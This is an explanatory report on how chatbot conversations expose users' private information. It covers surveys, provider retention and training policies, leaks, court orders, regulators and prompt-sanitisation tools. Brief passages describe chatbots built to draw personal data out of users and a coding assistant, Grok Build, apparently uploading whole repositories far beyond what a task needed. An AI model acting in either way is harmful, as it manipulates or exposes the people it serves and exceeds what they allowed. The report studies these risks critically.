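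If the person in Leeds tells a neurologist about seizures, medical confidentiality applies. If the neurologist passes the same facts to an insurer without permission, the information has a different recipient and is under a different rule, and most people would call that a breach. It is less clear which rule applies to what someone tells a chatbot. The user may think of it as something like a conversation with a doctor, while the provider's policy permits monitoring, human review and perhaps training.

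In a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and below text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health, 35% about their finances and 27% about mental health.

Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied at random in who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose and on which subjects. They also varied in whether the user had consented and whether anyone had anonymised the chats or removed identifying details. On average, participants rated the sharing 38 out of 100 for how appropriate it was and 67 out of 100 for how much it would concern them.

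Only the safeguards had a statistically significant effect. Failing to tell users about the collection lowered the appropriateness score by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2, and not anonymising the chats by a little over 1. The recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a government agency) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference.

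Under contextual integrity, the recipient should matter, but perhaps users object to any onward sharing. People who judge 30 similar paragraphs may also stop paying attention to details, which would explain why even the significant effects were small. The scenarios concerned sharing after ChatGPT had received the text, so they don't show how people feel about the provider reading it. Two of the safeguards that people valued, anonymising and removing details, often leave enough information for a model to infer the rest, as the experiments on cleaned conversations showed.

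### How well people predict what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in the United States each read four short comments written by a language model. Each comment let a model infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, without knowing that only one was correct. Two of the five possible ratings counted as spotting the trait, so someone who chose ratings at random would succeed 40% of the time.

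The participants spotted 48%. They did best on location and relationship status, with more than 60% right, and worst on occupation, with 21%. Only 8% spotted all four traits, while 14% missed all four, about the share that random clicking would produce. They also often suspected traits that the text did not reveal, so underrating the models does not fully explain their errors.

Next, the researchers told participants the correct trait and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same task, but an automated redaction tool did no better than the participants. One comment said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", which suggested that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. Of the rewrites that the researchers analysed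 in detail, 60% used this kind of rewording, which was the least effective approach. Replacing a specific detail with a general one or making the text more ambiguous worked nearly twice as often.

The participants were protecting invented strangers, and they knew that the survey was about privacy. They might recognise more clues in their own messages, but they would probably look for them less often, because nobody warns a person asking a chatbot for a recipe that the ingredients may suggest where they grew up.

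### Mistaken beliefs about who can see a message

An early interview study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), found that users gave ChatGPT their medical conditions to get advice, their weight and height to get diet plans, and their work history to improve their CVs. Some pasted in emails that other people had sent them. Wang, Taft and colleagues report that some of the interviewees thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and did not know that models can memorise training data.

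Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning*, surveyed ten computer science students before and after they tried a chatbot with privacy tools. Beforehand, one student wrote that ChatGPT keeps sensitive details in a database forever, so "any other user interacting with ChatGPT could ask targeted questions" and get those details.

This belief combines the two threat models. Other users can't search a provider's stored conversations, and at most could extract what a later model had memorised from those conversations. Another student described the risk more accurately after the study, writing that an attacker could prompt the model for information from users who had agreed to let the company train on their chats.

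This mistake can lead people to choose the wrong protection. Someone worried mainly about other users might opt out of training and consider the problem solved, although the provider still receives and stores every message. The study was too small to show how common the belief is, but these students should understand the technology better than most users do.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, found a similar mismatch among 354 people in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support. They showed each participant four of nine privacy controls and asked how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot. The option to delete conversations or an account reassured people most, although many doubted that deletion would remove everything. Participants had trouble understanding both training opt-outs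 and local processing, which runs the model on the user's own device. Yet local processing was the only one of the nine controls that would keep the text from reaching the provider.

### Why people share what they call sensitive

Tran and colleagues describe a stark disconnect between their participants' concern and their behaviour. Part of it is only apparent, because calling a conversation sensitive may mean that it should stay between the people involved, not that it should never take place. People also consider their phone calls sensitive, and still make them. But this does not explain all of the disconnect, because the participants did not expect their chats to stay private. On average, they scored the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 out of 100.

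Need explains much of the rest. People have to mention their epilepsy to get useful advice about it from a chatbot. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general chatbots for mental health, several participants felt they had nowhere else to turn, which made them more willing to skip privacy checks. Some had concluded that nobody can fully protect their data. A participant in another interview study, *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), said it was easier to be candid because the chatbot didn't judge them. Several people in that study had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy terms at the time, so some users act on their privacy concerns but still disclose personal information.

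Users leave names in translation requests, or a colleague's phone number at the bottom of a pasted email, because removing them takes time, even though the model rarely needs these details. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), the same ten students worked through summaries, searches and emails containing other people's personal details. In the first session, without a privacy warning, they concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. This fits the high rates that Karnam and colleagues measured for job searches and email drafting. Because such details can belong to other people, some of the people at risk never chose to use a chatbot.

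Mistaken beliefs probably explain how people try to protect themselves better than they explain whether people share. Most users in Tran and colleagues' survey already suspected that their chats weren't private. In the inference study, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four traits, even after learning that a model could work them out. Better information would therefore change only some people's behaviour. It would help most with risks that users can't easily see, such as inference from an innocent remark.

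The chatbot's design also affects how much people share. In a longitudinal experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations shared more opinions and personal experiences than a control group. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to draw out personal data, and the one running on the largest of three models obtained the most. Karnam and colleagues found a weaker, purely observational link. People disclosed something in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like expressions, such as saying it was glad, and in 20% when it didn't.

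Memory therefore increases exposure in two ways, because the service also adds saved details to later prompts. Someone who once mentioned epilepsy in a conversation about medicines may send that detail to the provider again when asking about driving lessons.

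## What providers keep, and who has obtained it

Providers publish how long they plan to keep messages, so the person in Leeds can look up the rule that covers a message about epilepsy. Finding out who has read a stored message is much harder. The public learns this mostly from security researchers, court files and the companies' own admissions.

### Ordinary accounts

In 2025 Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described a study of privacy policies, which found that six leading American developers, including Meta, trained their models on what users typed. Only some let users opt out. The table gives the main rules for ordinary accounts in late 2026, except for xAI, whose rules come mostly from a May 2025 help page.

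| | Trains on chats? | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary or private chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days | Tailors adverts to chats on the free and cheapest plans |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the training setting is on | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | No training on them | Does not sell users' data |
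| Google | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to three years | 72 hours | Does not use chats for adverts |
| Meta | Yes | Follows Meta's general privacy policy | Disappear by default | Tailors adverts to chats |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days | Does not share data for advertising |

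Some of the choices require users to give up features or control over their text. Google uses a single setting, Keep activity, for both saved history and training, so anyone who wants Gemini to save chats has to accept training on them. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Workspace apps. OpenAI used to tie history to training in the same way, but separated the two in April 2024, according to Mireshghallah and Li. People who use xAI's Grok chatbot without logging in hide their account name, but according to xAI (2025), those outside the European Union and the United Kingdom may then be unable to opt out of training.

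Anthropic made the largest recent change. Until autumn 2025, it did not train on consumers' chats unless they had reported the material to the company. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a training setting and gave existing users until 8 October to choose, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while Stanford HAI describes it as training by default unless the user opts out. Stanford HAI's description seems closer to what most users encountered, since the pop-up's switch was already set to allow training.

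Users who allow training also let Anthropic keep their chats for up to five years, in a form detached from their identity. This period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so adding one line to a conversation from 2024 brings it under the five-year limit. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or models already trained. Detaching chats from users' identities gives limited protection, as the experiments on cleaned conversations showed.

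Giving feedback on an answer can override a user's choice to keep their chats out of training. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, down from the limit of ten years that Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025. When a Gemini user with saved activity off sends feedback, Google also receives up to the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for three years. Mireshghallah and Li call OpenAI's version of this practice deceptive because what looks like a rating overrides an earlier opt-out.

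Providers may keep chats longer when their safety systems flag them. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged chats to improve its models even if the user has opted out. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, dated May 2026, sets no fixed limit on how long the company may keep content that led to a ban. A question about epilepsy probably wouldn't be flagged, but a question about how many epilepsy tablets would be dangerous might be, and the person asking couldn't easily tell.

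All five companies let people read some chats. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read them to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these uses. OpenAI also logs every access, which should discourage casual snooping, though the company itself checks the log. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) describes both software and people reviewing what users tell its AI.

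Providers still store temporary chats, but for less time than ordinary ones. Google keeps them for 72 hours, partly in case a system fails, and uses up to the last 24 hours of the conversation to answer the next message. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation, it becomes an ordinary one and the account's usual training setting applies. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (May 2026) describes Incognito Chat, which runs the model in sealed hardware that Meta says it cannot see into.

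Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's ordinary chats with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on its platforms in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees adverts for hiking boots. Users can adjust which adverts they see, but MacRumors (2025) reported that they could not opt out of the use of their chats. Fortune (2025) reported that when Meta announced the change, it pointed to its general privacy policy on the storage of chats.

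Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects to show adverts. This exclusion should cover the Leeds message. But it depends on recognising the subject, so it is less clear what happens to a request for recipes for the ketogenic diet, which doctors sometimes prescribe for epilepsy, or a question about selling a car after losing a driving licence.

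People who never use Meta's AI can appear in its records too. Facebook's revised policy covers information that other people give the AI about a user, including messages that the user sent them (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, but it may receive information from them about purchases, which it uses to measure whether adverts worked.

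### Business customers and the case for keeping chats

Companies that pay for access can get terms that individuals can't. Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI offers this to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models. It keeps other API customers' prompts in its logs for 30 days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception to zero data retention, in which the company keeps suspect images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

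Zero retention shortens exposure but does not hide the prompt from the provider, and the customer relies on the provider to discard it. It would still have changed the outcome of several incidents below, because there would have been no stored record to subpoena or steal.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, prompts to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors are stored for at least 30 days by default, including when they are sent through other companies' clouds. The rule also covers Anthropic's consumer apps. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that several businesses already had zero-retention agreements.

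Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse is harder to detect when a system checks each request and then discards it. An attacker can divide a task among many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless, and such a system can't connect them. It also can't easily notice that a thief is using a customer's stolen login, because that shows up as a change from the usual pattern. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission.

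This is a good reason to store prompts for a few weeks, but it doesn't establish who should store them. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across prompts that remain on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It also plans a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule.

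Anthropic then developed its own alternative with more than 100 customers, many of them banks and other regulated firms. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the logs and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. A bank with lawyers and a large budget could thus change the terms within months. Both designs are for organisations, and people with consumer accounts have no equivalent way to hold their logs.

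Providers say they also keep data to meet legal duties and to improve quality. The legal duties cover financial records, court orders and reports of abuse. To improve quality, Google's reviewers assess whether answers are inaccurate, harmful or poor and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. Users also want some storage so that they can return to past conversations.

The need to connect suspicious sessions explains a 30-day retention period much better than a five-year one, which Anthropic attributes to model development and safety improvements. Outsiders also can't check how carefully companies handle the text they keep. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that little is visible from outside about what companies remove before training.

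### Faults and uploads

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users were seeing the titles of strangers' conversations. A bug in an open-source program that managed a cache, a store of recent data that speeds up a service, sometimes returned one user's data to another. OpenAI found that people might also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The leak happened outside the model, so training ChatGPT with differential privacy, even with a very small ε, would not have prevented it.

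In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys to the company's systems. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz's researchers could read the chats, and others may have found them earlier. Shorter logs or a password would have reduced the exposure.

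In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), was copying entire code repositories to company-controlled storage, which its users did not expect. Axios reported that in one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. Repositories often contain passwords and access keys as well as code. The uploads appeared to stop after the researcher published the findings, without any update on users' machines, so the company had probably changed something on its own servers.

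Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. SpaceXAI said it never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements. Developers may still have to replace exposed passwords, because deletion doesn't make them safe again. It remained unclear how many people the uploads affected, how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had opened it and how customers could confirm the deletion. Outsiders could measure the data leaving a computer but not what happened to it afterwards.

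Differential privacy could have helped only if SpaceXAI had later trained a model on the repositories, and it would not have protected the copies in storage. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential material, including source code, into ChatGPT. Samsung's managers had reason to fear that a later model might repeat the code. Differential privacy could have reduced that risk, but it would not have protected the copy OpenAI already had.

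Thieves can also get chat histories by using stolen login details, without breaking into the provider. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details that appeared on criminal markets. Malware had collected such details from people's devices. A buyer who logs in sees whatever history the account has saved, so the provider's storage rules determine how much a thief can see.

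### Shared links

Many chatbots let a user create a link to a conversation. In July 2025 journalists found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about health and relationships. Users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many seem not to have understood what this meant, and The Decoder describes the exposure as inadvertent. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages.

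Weeks later, reporters found more than 370,000 Grok conversations that search engines had indexed through shared links. xAI's help page had warned that a search engine might index a link if the user posted it publicly, for example on social media, so someone who sent a link to one friend would not have expected the conversation to appear on Google.

Anyone could find and read these chats through a search engine. The pages often left out names, but the text still contained clues to who had written it. Neither company had meant to publish a collection of chats, and k-anonymity doesn't suit free text. Making links private by default and telling search engines not to index them would have been far simpler than anonymizing the chats.

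### Chats in court

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because ChatGPT allegedly reproduces its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers, but not Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero retention. When a user with a covered account deleted a chat that June, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy under a legal hold.

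OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it said that it would still store some data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it, and that only a small legal and security team could access the data. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. At that point it had not given the preserved data to the Times or the court.

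The publishers also asked for a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed by OpenAI. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the case. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and most will never know that their conversations were included.

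People are probably reasonably well protected in this setting, though more by the court's confidentiality order than by the removal of the details. The recipients are lawyers and experts bound by that order, and they have no obvious reason to identify anyone.

This is the only case where a training-time method might have mattered indirectly. If ChatGPT had never reproduced articles from its training data, the publishers would have had less reason to search users' chats for examples. But they also object to the copying of articles for training, so they would very likely have sued anyway.

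Criminal investigators seek particular people's chats. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included his prompt from months earlier asking ChatGPT for a picture of a crowd fleeing a burning forest. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose personal data when the law requires it or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

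In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's conversations with Claude about his case were not protected as conversations with a lawyer would be. The defendant, a financial executive accused of fraud, had used Claude to work through his possible defence and then sent the results to his lawyers. Agents found the documents when they searched his home. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, and that the defendant had acted without his lawyers' direction. Anthropic's right to disclose prompts therefore weakened the defendant's legal protection, even though the government had obtained the documents from him.

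In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. He treated the exchanges as her preparation for the lawsuit, which the other side normally may not see, and he treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person. The rulings are partly compatible, because a person without a lawyer does the preparation that a lawyer would otherwise direct. Both came from trial-level courts and do not bind other judges.

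Users or their families sometimes need chat records as evidence. Several families have sued OpenAI over relatives who used ChatGPT before they died by suicide. MacRumors (2026) points out that these lawsuits have relied on chat logs the plaintiffs recovered, and that the families would have had far less evidence without them. A service that stores nothing protects its users from investigators and thieves, but it also makes legal claims against the company harder to prove. Meta's disappearing chats have this drawback, which a person choosing a privacy setting is unlikely to consider.

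### How common this is

These cases are not enough to estimate how often stored chats reach outsiders. They became public because a researcher reported a security hole, a journalist searched for shared links or a prosecutor filed a document. A thief who copies a database has no reason to announce it, and a company that keeps poor access records may not notice. Only the March 2023 fault came with anything like a rate, and that 1.2% covers only the payment details of paying subscribers in one nine-hour window. Without the total number of Grok conversations, or even of shared ones, the figure of 370,000 is little help in estimating any one user's risk.

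Legal requests are easier to count because OpenAI regularly publishes figures on government requests for user data. These figures are a better guide to how common such requests are than the prosecutions that make the news. They don't include chats that police find on a suspect's phone, as in *Heppner*, or chats that one side in a civil case obtains from the other. The cases show that chats can be obtained in each of these ways, and that deleting a chat or opting out of training may not prevent it.

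### What regulators have said

European regulators have treated the model and stored prompts as separate problems. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued an opinion that, broadly, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. DP training could help a developer meet that test. But stored prompts linked to an account are personal data whatever the model reveals, so the developer would still need a lawful reason to keep them and a limit on how long it keeps them.

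A task force of the Board had already considered prompts in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It said that a company can't shift its responsibility to users with a clause that makes them answerable for what they type, and that it should tell them clearly if it may train on their text. In April 2025 the Board published a report by an outside expert that covers personal data in both the training and use of a chatbot, and treats users' inputs and the service's logs as risks in themselves.

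Google and OpenAI ask users to leave out confidential or sensitive details, which is in some tension with the task force's point. xAI goes further and asks them not to include any personal information in their questions. The companies are honest about who may read a chat, but their warnings are hard to follow for someone who wants advice about a diagnosis.

Italy's data protection authority has taken the strongest action against OpenAI, fining it €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not notified the authority of the March 2023 breach. It also criticised the lack of age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the decision is weak authority for what other providers must do. The two main findings correspond to the two threat models. DP training is relevant to the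 first, although it would not by itself provide a legal basis, but it does not affect a company's duty to report that strangers have seen its users' chats.

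## Tests of altering the prompt before it is sent

Google, OpenAI and xAI ask users to keep confidential or personal details out of their prompts, and software on the user's device can help. It can delete a detail, replace it, make it less specific or rewrite the whole message. It can then put the original details back into the answer. Researchers call this sanitisation. The user has to trust the software, but the provider receives only the altered text, so it can't store, train on or hand over anything more.

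### Preempt

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented a system called Preempt at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. They start from the observation that a model needs some details only for their form. A model translating a letter can work with any card number, as long as it looks like one. Other details matter for their value, such as the age and salary of someone who wants advice about a pension. Preempt handles a prompt in five steps:

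1. A model that recognises names, ages, card numbers and similar items marks each one in the prompt.
2. The software encrypts the details whose form is all that matters. It uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a value into another of the same form. The American social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers whose value matters.
4. It sends the altered prompt to the provider.
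5. It decrypts any encrypted details that appear in the answer, using a secret key that stays on the device. It can't undo the noise, so those numbers stay as they are.

For names, the software keeps a list of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames. A name's positions on the two lists form a six-digit number, which the software encrypts into another six-digit number that corresponds to another name. Because the encryption involves no randomness, a colleague always gets the same false name. This helps the model follow who did what in a long document. It also lets the provider connect everything a user has written about that colleague over several months, and the content may then reveal who the colleague is.

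The noise satisfies metric differential privacy. Ordinary local differential privacy requires any two messages to look nearly alike to the provider, which makes text useless at small ε. The metric version relaxes this according to the distance between two values:

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon\,|x - x'|}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

Preempt sends the number *i* in place of the true number *x* with a probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x-i|/2}$. This is meant to make ages one year apart hard to distinguish, but not necessarily ages thirty years apart.

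In their translation tests, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the software choose from the ages 10 to 99. If the user is 50 and ε is 1, the weight is 1 for age 50, 0.61 each for 49 and 51, 0.37 each for 48 and 52, and so on, to a total of about 4.08. The software therefore sends the true age 24% of the time. It sends an age within two years of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error is 1.9 years.

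Now suppose that the provider has narrowed the user's age to two equally likely values, 50 and one other. It sees the noisy age and picks the likelier of the two:

| The other possible age | How often the provider picks correctly |
|---|---|
| 51 | 62% |
| 55 | 86% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 80 | 99.97% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the noise hides the exact age but not the approximate age. That is sensible for a question about pensions. To give ages up to thirty years apart the ordinary guarantee at ε = 1, a user would need to set ε to 1/30 for each year. The software would then send the true age less than 2% of the time, and the age it sent would be off by about 20 years on average, so the advice would not suit the user.

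The protection also depends on the unit in which ε is measured. With ε = 1 per dollar, a salary changes by about two dollars on average, which is too little to protect it. In one of the paper's examples, a monthly salary of $12,000 becomes $11,500. For errors of that size to be typical, ε would have to be about 0.004 per dollar.

When a prompt contains several such numbers, the software divides ε among them. With four numbers, each gets 0.25, and the average error in the age rises to about eight years. The user can reduce this error by telling the software which numbers depend on each other. The software can then add noise only to the age and calculate the birth year from the result.

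### The bound in the published paper

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the prompt as a whole, in the form of a game. An attacker chooses two prompts of the same structure, receives the altered version of one and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of being right, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The theorem limits the advantage to

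$$e^{l\varepsilon} + \text{a negligible term}$$

where *l* is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. Since *l* and ε can't be negative, this limit is never below 1, and it allows an attacker who is always right. The conference version has the same formula as the preprint.

The error is in the proof, which replaces a probability with 1 near the end. The separate theorem on the noise is correct, and it implies that the advantage for a single number is at most $(e^{l\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{l\varepsilon}+1)$. For ages one year apart at ε = 1, this limit is 0.46. The advantage is smaller in practice, since the 62% in the table corresponds to about 0.24.

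### How well the answers survive

In the translation test, GPT-4o and other models translated 50 sentences from English into German and 50 into French. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference translation. For sentences containing names, GPT-4o scored negligibly lower with Preempt than on the original text (0.278 versus 0.287 in German, and 0.419 versus 0.432 in French).

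The retrieval test asked for facts from short documents, such as the arrival date of an order or which of two credit cards had the higher balance. Every answer was correct with Preempt. When the researchers replaced the details with random strings, GPT-4 answered 71% of the factual questions correctly, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit ZIP code. So keeping the format matters, although this comparison used only 31 questions. GPT-4 also found the details to be replaced in this test, which a real user could not allow because it would mean sending them to OpenAI. The balances received noise at ε = 1. If the unit was a dollar, the noise was too small to change which balance was higher or to conceal either one.

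To test long documents, the researchers replaced the characters' names in summaries of books and films, which averaged 534 words, and asked GPT-4o questions about the plots. Its answers scored 0.934 for similarity in meaning to its answers on the original summaries. Without the step that restores the names, they scored 0.523. Answers to unrelated questions scored 0.146.

In all three tests, the answer hardly depended on the hidden details, so there was no conflict of the kind that the no-free-lunch theorem describes. A fourth test, on financial reports, did involve such a conflict, because the model had to calculate with the noisy figures:

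| ε | Median error in the answer |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 40% |

An error of 4% may be acceptable to someone planning a budget, but not to someone filling in a tax return.

### What Preempt leaves in the text

Preempt can protect only the details it finds. The preprint reports that Preempt found 97% of them in the translation tests and 92% of the characters' names in the summaries. It tended to miss unusual names, which identify people better than common ones do.

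A message can reveal something private even if no single word in it is sensitive. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a message saying that a neighbour is in an abusive marriage. They leave this problem to future work, and their published paper excludes details of a user's mental health from the system's scope. In the Leeds message, Preempt would change the age by a year or two. The types of detail it lists include ZIP codes but not towns. The epilepsy would go to the provider unaltered, and removing it would make the question pointless.

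### Letting the user choose

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that leaves these choices to the user. When someone stops typing in ChatGPT, the extension highlights personal details. The user can replace a detail with a label or ask for a vaguer version. For example, a street address in a request for a day out in New York becomes "near Central Park". When the answer arrives, the extension replaces the labels with the original details.

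Twelve people who said they were worried about privacy tried two versions of a tool that highlights personal details in a message before it is sent. One version used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights that runs on a good laptop. The other used GPT-4o and served only as a benchmark, since checking a message with OpenAI's model exposes it to OpenAI. On 240 sample texts, 94% of what each version highlighted was in fact personal information, but Llama 3 found only 63% of the personal details present, while GPT-4o found 88%. If a message contains five such details and the misses are independent, Llama 3 will find all five about 10% of the time and GPT-4o about 53%.

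The participants got a satisfactory answer in 49 of 58 attempts. They removed or generalised about eight details per attempt with the GPT-4o version and four with the Llama version, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to show a modest difference, but similar ratings are plausible because users can't easily see what a tool has missed. The weaker version may therefore give false confidence. One participant who did notice a missed detail stopped trusting the tool at once.

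Altering the prompts mostly made the answers only slightly worse. GPT-4o compared the answers to the original and altered prompts on a scale where 3 meant equally good and lower scores favoured the original. Content scores were between 2.7 and 2.9 for emails, letters and the participants' own prompts, and 2.4 for a data table full of labels. One participant removed some health information and expected a worse answer, but got a very similar one. People may overestimate how much personal information a model needs, though one case is weak evidence.

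### Letting a local model write the request

A small model on the device can also read the user's message and write a new prompt without the private details, as Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) propose in *PAPILLON*. The provider's model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original message.

The researchers tested this on 237 real messages from WildChat, mainly job applications, financial matters and emails. A judge model decided how often each arrangement produced an answer at least as good as the one the user had originally received from ChatGPT or GPT-4:

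| Arrangement | Answers judged at least as good | Private details sent to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full message | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the details deleted | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 rewriting, GPT-4o-mini answering | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 alone, on the device | 81.5% | 0% |

The zero in the second row was guaranteed, because the researchers used the deleted passages to define what counted as private. Rewriting clearly preserved quality better than deletion. But the last row weakens the case for rewriting, because Llama 3.1, which also has 8 billion weights, came within four percentage points of the full system without sending anything. That gap is nine or ten messages out of 237, small enough to be chance, and the judge agreed with human raters only 65% to 71% of the time. When Li and colleagues changed the provider's model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4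 Turbo, the system's score rose only from 83.8% to 87.4%, although the two models scored 64.3% and 91.0% on their own. The local model evidently accounted for most of the system's quality. Harder tasks might show a larger benefit from the provider's model.

Rewriting a prompt can also lose the task. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who compared PAPILLON with Preempt, gave PAPILLON a request to translate a sentence about the execution of a sixteen-year-old in Iran. Its local model rewrote the request as one for information about international law on sentencing minors. In the test on book and film summaries, 80% of the rewritten prompts still contained characters' names. The researchers acknowledge they may not have set PAPILLON up as well as its designers would have.

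### Combining the methods

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compares eight techniques on the same 1,300 invented prompts, which contain 4,014 marked details. Four are practical now: answering on the device, redaction, rewriting by a local model, and random word replacement. The others change how or where the provider's model runs. A detail counts as leaked if any piece of it at least four characters long appears in the outgoing text.

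| Method | Names and contact details | Passwords and keys | People described without names | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Answering easy prompts on the device | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| All three | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

Redaction contributes little to the headline figure of 0.6%. A model with 3 billion weights classified 94% of the prompts in that group as easy enough to answer on the device. Only 6% went to the provider, and a leak rate of 13.9% on those would give about 0.8% overall. The effect is stronger in the third column, which covers descriptions such as a chief financial officer whose wife works for a competitor. Redaction and rewriting left a recognisable piece of 94% of such descriptions, so almost all the improvement to 43.6% came from prompts that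 never left the device.

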